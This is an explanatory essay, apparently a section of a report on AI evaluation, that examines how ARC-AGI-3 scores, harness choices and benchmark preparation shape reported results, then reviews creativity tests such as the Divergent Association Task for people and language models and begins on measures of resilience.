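A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Without squaring, the scores would be 50 and 10 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. In its official runs, it stops a model at five times the human count to save money, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 per cent. A model that would need 100 actions is stopped at 50 and scores zero.

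Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A model that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15 of the total, or 66.7 per cent, however efficiently it plays.

Accounts of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it in April 2026. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it is now the median person among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. One reason for the change was that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, however well the person played afterwards.

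The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that a player can make up for one weak level. Suppose a model beats the baseline comfortably on the first four levels of a five-level game and scores 80 per cent on the last. Under the old cap, its game score was (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8)/15, or 93 per cent. Under the new cap, the result is 103 per cent, which the foundation reduces to 100. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132 per cent on a level, because it caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give a maximum of 115. This difference can affect how far strong levels offset weak ones, but no game score can exceed 100 per cent under either version. The two April changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

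### What the human baseline means

A score of 100 per cent does not represent the average person. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore follows from how it selected the games. If every tester had only a 20 per cent chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would finish it 62 per cent of the time.

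The baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, since it uses only those who completed the level. In the foundation's data on the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) were successful. All ten testers of the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester scored 48 per cent. These figures contradict the commentator Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent.

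The forum commenter momom2 compares the method to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is unfair in one respect, because the foundation published its selection rule and its data. But momom2 is right that "humans 100 per cent, AI below 1 per cent" compared AI with successful players on games that people had already shown they could finish. The gap at launch was still very large, even against an average tester at 48 per cent.

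The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 private games cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The climb during 2026

The best official score at launch was 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would have scored 6.7 per cent. The leading models therefore either failed most of these first levels, which the designers intended as tutorials, or needed far more actions than people to complete them.

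Models released in the following weeks did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and later that month Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

On 3 September, less than six months after the launch, the foundation published its results for GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

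The foundation announced the results of its annual contest and new scores for commercial models on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent.

Contest entries are a separate category because teams build them for the benchmark and run them with limited computing power. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent, using open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning score a year earlier was 24 per cent.

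### The harness dispute

The same model can score very differently depending on what the harness lets it remember. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt. Between moves, a model loses its private reasoning and keeps only the notes it wrote in its replies. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, with an incomplete record of what it had already tried.

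OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised older history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote roughly a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings give a fairer measure of the model because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

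The foundation chose a simpler design because a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. A shared interface also prevents a model from getting credit for the ingenuity of the engineers who built its harness. The foundation held that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task.

Chollet's reply, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, conceded much of OpenAI's case. Chollet would still exclude harnesses that someone built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. General settings that every customer can use are acceptable, even if they differ between companies, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. The table shows them for four models, with OpenAI's own figure of 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol:

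| Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI seems to have the better argument if the aim is to compare models with people. Human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model in the standard harness doesn't remember its earlier thinking, so its score depends partly on how well it writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out the rules of a game.

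GPT-6 Astra's other results support this reading. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the provider's features, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, where it did twice as well at "none" as at "low". A measure of the model's adaptability should not vary this much when the same model solves nearly every game with the provider's features.

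The standard harness remains useful for checking whether a model can manage without special features. But anyone who quotes an ARC-AGI-3 score should name the harness, because the choice of harness can affect the score more than a new generation of models does. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, whereas switching harnesses had raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

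### Adaptability or preparation

Scores with the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent, so the harness cannot explain the whole increase, and the models must have changed too. They may have become better at learning unfamiliar games in general, or their developers may have given them practice at similar games.

Recordings of play show a real change in how the models behave. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the spring, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to combine their observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified another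 game as the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves on that theory.

By July, Opus 5 was translating games into algebraic notation and writing equations for reflections. It solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The foundation attributed this to stronger logical reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. With the provider's features, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

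Models tended either to fail completely or to play about as efficiently as people once they had understood a game. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. When models perform this way, the score is close to a count of completed levels, so the squared ratio may add less information than its designers hoped.

The recordings are good evidence that the models worked out rules during play and did not simply repeat memorised solutions, but they can't show where that ability came from. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also form the right hypothesis quickly and waste few moves. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games.

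Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private, held-out benchmark of interactive puzzle games, give some support to the idea that Opus 5 was prepared for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the results cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

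The comparison of the two gains is weaker evidence than the results on individual games, because the benchmarks use different scales. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to Alberto, so Opus 5 scored twenty times as much. Part of this increase may come from the squaring. When the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that halves its actions from 40 to 20 raises its level score from 6 to 25 per cent. It is harder to explain how a model could state a game's rules before its first move without earlier practice. Doing worse on an unusual combination of rules also fits preparation better than a general gain in adaptability, though a single game is weak evidence.

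A specially built harness, prepared in advance, can raise a score substantially without any change to the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Opus 4.8 played the public games, Fable 5 took over those where it scored below 80, and the combined score was 99 per cent. The method resembles scientific reasoning and may help with other tasks. But the foundation does not accept scores on public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because a designer can study those games in advance. To show this, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

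The foundation also commissioned harnesses from researchers who had access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

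The example does not quite support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and not to another. Difficulty for humans doesn't explain why the model scored zero on BP35, since at least ten of 14 people got through six or more of its levels. BP35 may still be harder than TR87, as 2 of the 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The safer conclusion is that a harness can transfer very unevenly, and that its average score on familiar games is a poor guide to its score on a new one.

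The contest results support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest systems as purpose-built. Tufa Labs' system scored 72.56 per cent, more than GPT-6.2 Astra did with the standard harness, but this does not imply that it is more adaptable outside these games. A small network won an earlier contest, in 2025, with 12.58 per cent. It learned which actions would change the picture and used this to guide its exploration. The foundation described this as informed search that relied on chance to reach a winning combination.

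Preparation may also improve adaptability, because practice across many kinds of games may make a model better at learning new ones. The leading models can now work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, including private games that their developers have not seen, which is evidence of a real improvement. How far that improvement extends beyond games of this kind is much less clear. In Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 roughly measures E, the experience that a model needs within each game. It leaves out P, the model's prior knowledge, and after a year in which every developer knew the format, P is probably where the models differ most from the human testers.

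The foundation is similarly cautious about its own benchmark. It called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated its position from the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a fixed goal that the player can reach. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They also test how well a player learns a new task, whereas LePine's experiment tested how well people coped when the rules of a familiar task suddenly changed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

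## Measuring creativity

A request for a new idea has no right answer to score against, unlike ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to find rules that a designer has already written. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as novel and useful, or at least appropriate to the task, and both qualities are hard to score.

How novel an answer is depends on whose answers it is compared with. Grinding a brick into red pigment is a rare suggestion if one person in a hundred makes it, but it might be common in a class of painters, and a language model may have read it on a website. Usefulness can take years to show, and experts may disagree about it. The National Research Council's *Adaptability and Inventiveness* (2015) adds that creative people sometimes reframe a problem so well that the solution then looks obvious. A rater who saw only the solution would give it a low mark.

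Novelty and appropriateness also trade off against each other. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, common verbs scored lowest for novelty and highest for appropriateness, and creative answers fell in between. A test that scores only novelty will therefore rate random answers above creative ones.

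### Four tests designed for people

In J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick, usually within a few minutes. Scorers count the answers (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), and may also rate the amount of detail (elaboration). Some researchers have raters judge originality, while others measure it by how rare an answer is. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, three raters scored each use of a pen from 1 to 5, and a person's originality score was the average of those ratings. In *Intact microstructure of the right corticostriatal pathway predicts creative ability*, answers that fewer people gave scored higher for originality. Three judges in that study also rated creative quality and detail, with a reliability between 0.74 and 0.82.

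Computers can do the scoring almost as well as people. *Creative Motivation and Self-Efficacy Moderate the Differences in Individual Creativity Performance* found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between automatic and manual scores for the uses people suggested for plastic bottles and drinking straws. But people's scores on those objects correlated only 0.51 to 0.79 with their scores on chopsticks and newspapers, so a person's score on one object only roughly predicts their score on another, even when the scorers agree closely.

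The Torrance tests are a larger battery with verbal tasks, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and drawing tasks, such as completing an unfinished picture. In one task, people have ten minutes to list unusual uses for cardboard boxes. Two trained raters in *The Impact of Emotional Intelligence on Domain-Specific Creativity* agreed at 0.93 on originality, 0.97 on fluency and 0.92 on flexibility. This agreement between raters doesn't show that a person would get the same score a month later.

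To check whether such tests predict creative achievement, researchers often use a questionnaire that totals a person's accomplishments in ten artistic and scientific fields. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 between Alternative Uses scores and self-reported achievement. The higher figure comes from Kyung Hee Kim's 2008 analysis, in which the Torrance tests predicted achievement better than other tests of this kind.

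The correlation of 0.22 between divergent thinking tests and creative achievement accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in achievement between people. Intelligence tests predict achievement nearly as well. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found a correlation of 0.16. The two kinds of test overlap only a little. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.25 between them across 112 studies. Given these three correlations, both tests together should account for about 6 per cent of the differences in achievement.

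*Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* points out that even a perfect test of idea generation could not predict achievement perfectly, because achievement also takes motivation, persistence, opportunity and money. Prediction can be better within one organisation, where careers are more alike. The National Research Council describes a study of 1,819 US Army officers who spent 12 minutes listing the consequences of five imagined situations. Several scores from this test, combined, correlated 0.58 with rank, although rank is not creative achievement. The scores also improved predictions of most career outcomes after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and expertise.

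The Divergent Association Task (DAT) needs no human raters. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, asked 8,914 people for ten words as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the contexts in which the word appears. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and

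DAT score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words.

Scorers normally use the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Suppose for simplicity that someone gives only three, "cat", "dog" and "thimble", with a cosine of 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The distances are 20, 90 and 90, which average to a score of 67. Replacing "dog" with a word at a distance of 90 from both "cat" and "thimble" would raise the score to 90.

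Nakajima and colleagues describe the DAT's test–retest reliability in people as high, and Schapiro and colleagues report that it correlates with the Alternative Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51. The DAT's connection with achievement is mostly indirect. If the DAT predicted achievement only through what it shares with the Alternative Uses Task, its correlation with achievement would be between 0.05 and 0.11, the product of the correlation between the two tests and the Alternative Uses Task's own correlation with achievement.

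In Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, researchers ask people to make something in a particular field, such as a poem or a collage, and experts in that field rate the results. Studies commonly report reliabilities between about 0.7 and 0.9 for the panel of judges. *Relationships among creativity indices* calls the procedure taxing but valid. The judges rate a creative product directly, so unlike the other tests, the method doesn't depend on a correlation with achievement. But a rating of one poem is weak evidence of how creative the poet's other poems are, and almost no evidence of whether the poet could design a bridge.

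### Why random words score well

Two words count as distant if they seldom appear in similar contexts, which is true of most pairs of words in a dictionary. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary will therefore score well on the DAT. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 sets of ten random nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and compared their average score with those of leading language models. No model family beat the random draws at any setting. The researchers had replaced the usual embeddings, which tend to inflate scores for rare words, so the rarity of the random nouns is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

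Like drawing words at random, choosing them by their embedding distances involves no ideas, but it produces even higher scores. A simple program that Schapiro and colleagues wrote to do this scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

The DAT at least rejects strings that are not real nouns. Measures of distance between longer texts often have no such filter, so gibberish can raise the score. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had models write metaphors at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o mini's metaphors became unusually diverse, but about one in seven of the words in them was not a real word.

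The DAT is still informative about people because they don't normally pick words at random. They search their memories, and a high score suggests that they searched widely. The same score from a program supports that conclusion only if the program chose its words in a similar way.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the test by adding a cue. The test-taker must give words that differ from each other but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "whole". A model's answers count only if they are more relevant to the cues than random nouns. On this version, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced ones gave more relevant but less varied words. Adding the cue stops the test from rewarding random words, but being related to a cue is a very weak form of usefulness.

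### How language models score

Comparisons between models and the average person have produced conflicting results. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the DAT. GPT-4 and several other leading models released up to June 2025 beat the human average. But *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses in which people did slightly better.

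The choice of people to compare models with explains part of the disagreement. The human average was 78.4 in the comparison by Schapiro and colleagues, but 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026). A model average of 81.1 looks clearly better than 78.4 but about level with 80.86, although small differences in scoring make the comparison rough. Zhuo and colleagues also tested 35 models ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased.

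Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also report that the top half of people scored higher on average than every model. This comparison favours people, because the researchers chose the top half by the same scores that they then averaged. For each model, they averaged all its answers. Even if people differed only by luck, the top half of a normal distribution would average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or about five points with the spread that Zhuo and colleagues found. A fairer comparison would test the top half again and use only their new scores.

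Other tests give mixed results too. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three tests to 102 people and 22 models. The models scored slightly higher on the Alternative Uses Task and the DAT. People scored higher on Forward Flow, which starts from one word and measures how far a chain of associations moves from it. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models matched the average person on a similar task, but the best person scored higher than the best model (0.850 versus 0.825).

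### Whether a score means the same in a model

A comparison between people and models assumes measurement invariance. This means that test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score given trait and group) = P(score given trait).

If the parts of a creativity test relate to creativity differently in models and in people, a model and a person who both score 81 need not be equally creative. A full check would compare these relationships in the two groups. Schapiro and colleagues ran a more limited check of whether four word tests predict how models perform on creative tasks, as they are supposed to for people. They gave the tests to 55 models and compared the scores with the models' results on seven benchmarks.

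DAT scores correlated with creative writing scores at 0.49, 0.61 and 0.76 on three benchmarks. All three correlations remained significant after the researchers removed the part of the writing scores that MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, could predict. They are much higher than the correlations between creativity tests and achievement in people. But language models grade the writing on two of the three benchmarks, and they may have the same biases as the models they grade.

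The Remote Associates Test, by contrast, seems mostly to measure general capability in models. It asks for one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Its correlations with creative writing fell from between 0.44 and 0.62 to between 0.08 and 0.28 after the same adjustment. Some writing benchmarks also closely track general capability. One correlates 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so even a test that predicted the benchmark perfectly would correlate only √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49, with the part that MMLU-Pro does not predict.

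None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were when it answered the same question many times. GPT-5.4, for example, had the highest DAT score of the 55 models, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". According to the theory behind these tests, creative people have many remote associations of similar strength, which should help them both to connect distant ideas and to avoid repeating themselves. The tests' failure to predict variety is therefore the clearest sign that the scores mean something different in models than in people.

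Training may separate the two abilities. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

### Good answers that resemble each other

A DAT score measures the distances between words within one list, not between lists. Suppose a model has learned one list that scores 85 points and gives it every time. It beats a human average of about 80 on every attempt, but a thousand of its answers contain only ten different words. A thousand people would use far more.

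Real models come closer to this than one might expect. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. Two randomly chosen lists from the model will therefore both contain "ocean" at least 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), while two people will both write "car" about once in 5,000 pairs (0.014²).

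Using several different models doesn't solve the problem. Wenger and Kenett took seven models from different companies and measured how far their answers were from each other, then did the same for people:

| Test | Originality per answer: models | Originality per answer: people | Variety between answers: models | Variety between answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
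| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models tend to phrase their answers alike, which could make their ideas look more similar than they are. When the researchers compared only one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Task, the models' variety rose to 0.708, but people's rose to 0.850.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in ordinary requests. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot users and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from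 the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires a baseline. Answers to unrelated questions have similarities near 0.1, but they are a poor baseline because they don't share a topic. When the researchers instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic explains only part of the effect.

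The critics also dispute the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 new metaphors from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river, 13.6 per cent used a weaver, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied, since 85 per cent of the answers that offered only one metaphor used the river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried, so the example overstates the problem for other topics.

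The strongest part of the critique is that the Hivemind study collected no human answers. Dong and Yakura, however, had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors, then asked three models to do the same tasks while playing people with the same backgrounds. In the main comparison, every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than every human group's. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed 75.3 per cent as much variety as people working without AI. The people and the models wrote on the same topics, so a shared topic cannot explain the gap.

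Independent evaluators rated metaphors as more creative when writers took the ideas from an AI, but as a group these metaphors were less varied than those of writers who worked alone. When writers thought of the metaphor themselves and used the AI only to help explain it, the metaphors were about as varied as those written without AI. Each writer therefore has a reason to ask an AI for ideas, even though doing so makes the group's metaphors less varied.

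Models may also be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the queries from the Hivemind study, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text, so newer models could look more alike partly because they write lists of similar length and style.

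Prompting can make models' responses somewhat more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, variety on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised variety by changing the prompt, and Jiang and colleagues think developers should also preserve variety during training.

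### Research ideas before and after testing

Few creativity tests check whether an idea works. Two Stanford experiments did this for research ideas about language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 49 experts write research proposals, while an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, which again shows a lack of variety. The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know where the proposals came from, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

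In the follow-up experiment, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas:

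| Quality | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities before anyone tried them and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one score per idea, none of the final differences is significant. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

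Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and reviewers rated both groups of projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas. It is more likely that reviewers initially gave high ratings to ideas that sounded good. The AI system had chosen its proposals from a large pool by how well they ranked on paper, which would have favoured proposals that looked better than they were. Even the AI ideas' novelty ratings fell by a point, although the methods had not changed, so reviewers' impressions of novelty are also an uncertain measure. Across the projects, most correlations between scores before and after execution were weak.

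### Proofs as evidence of creativity

Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, AI systems have produced finished work that specialists consider original. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model.

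These results are creative achievements, like those the questionnaires count in people, and they avoid several weaknesses of the tests. Mathematicians had wanted answers to these problems long before anyone thought of using them to assess AI, so nobody chose them to make AI look good. A computer has also checked a version of OpenAI's proof. A correct proof needs no further trial, unlike a research proposal, which may fail when someone tries it. The model could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one.

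The evidence for novelty is expert judgement of a finished product, as in Amabile's method, but it comes from one quoted judge instead of a panel. Moshkovitz was unusually well qualified to judge this, having spent years on the problem. A new construction may still combine known techniques, as most human mathematics does.

One success shows that a system can do something, but not how often it will succeed. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve, so we can't calculate an average from the proofs to compare with a DAT score. The proofs also answer questions that people had already posed, and a computer can check them. An AI system can try many approaches to such a problem and discard the failures, which it cannot do as easily with a novel or a research programme.

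The proofs are also compatible with the findings about variety. An open problem needs only one correct solution, so a model that repeats itself can still succeed if one of its usual approaches works. To measure variety in mathematics, researchers would have to give a model the same problem many times and compare the proofs.

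## Measuring resilience

A mathematician can use a model that finds one correct proof in a hundred attempts, but an airline could not let a model with that record handle refunds. The airline needs an agent that works every time, including when a customer words a request oddly or the booking system stops responding. People often call this quality resilience, but the word covers at least four things. Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop and its main supplier goes bankrupt:

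| Meaning | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a disturbance | Sales hardly fall, because the agent holds spare stock | Size of the fall |
| Recovering from it | Sales halve, then return to normal in three weeks | Time to return |
| Continuing in a changed form | The shop drops the product and survives by selling others | Largest disturbance the shop survives |
| Performing consistently | On ordinary days, the agent handles identical orders identically | Variation between repeated runs |

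A shop can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a shop with no spare stock may lose half its sales overnight but still find a new supplier within days.

### Returning to normal and persisting

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience. A system is more stable the faster it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance and the less it fluctuates. Resilience, as Holling defines it, is the ability to absorb change and persist, even with wide fluctuations.

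The main example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare in most years, but in six outbreaks since the early 1700s it destroyed much of the mature balsam fir. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. The outbreaks therefore keep those species in the forest, and young fir grows back afterwards. Holling calls the forest highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient. By contrast, fish populations in the commercial fisheries of the Great Lakes were fairly constant, but human activity easily disrupted them.

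A long steady record doesn't show how much more disturbance a system could absorb. A small crater lake in Italy kept the same low productivity for more than 1,600 years, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake changed abruptly.

Later ecologists use "resilience" for both properties. Wageningen University's *resilience* defines engineering resilience as the time a system takes to return, and ecological resilience as the largest disturbance it can take without shifting into a different state. USGS's *ecological resilience* points out that engineering resilience assumes a single normal state. That assumption suits an agent that books flights, but an agent that runs a shop for years may do better by changing what the shop sells than by restoring its old sales.

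### Adding up lost performance

Engineers often combine the depth and the length of a failure in one number. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003) proposed the usual version in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, a paper on earthquakes. If Q(t) is performance at time t, as a percentage of normal, the loss is

R = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from the start of the disturbance to full recovery. A smaller R means more resilience.

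Suppose an earthquake cuts one hospital's power supply to 60 per cent of normal, and the supply recovers in a straight line over 10 hours. The loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 10, or 200 percent-hours. A second hospital's supply falls to 80 per cent and takes 20 hours to recover, so it loses ½ × 20 × 20, which is also 200.

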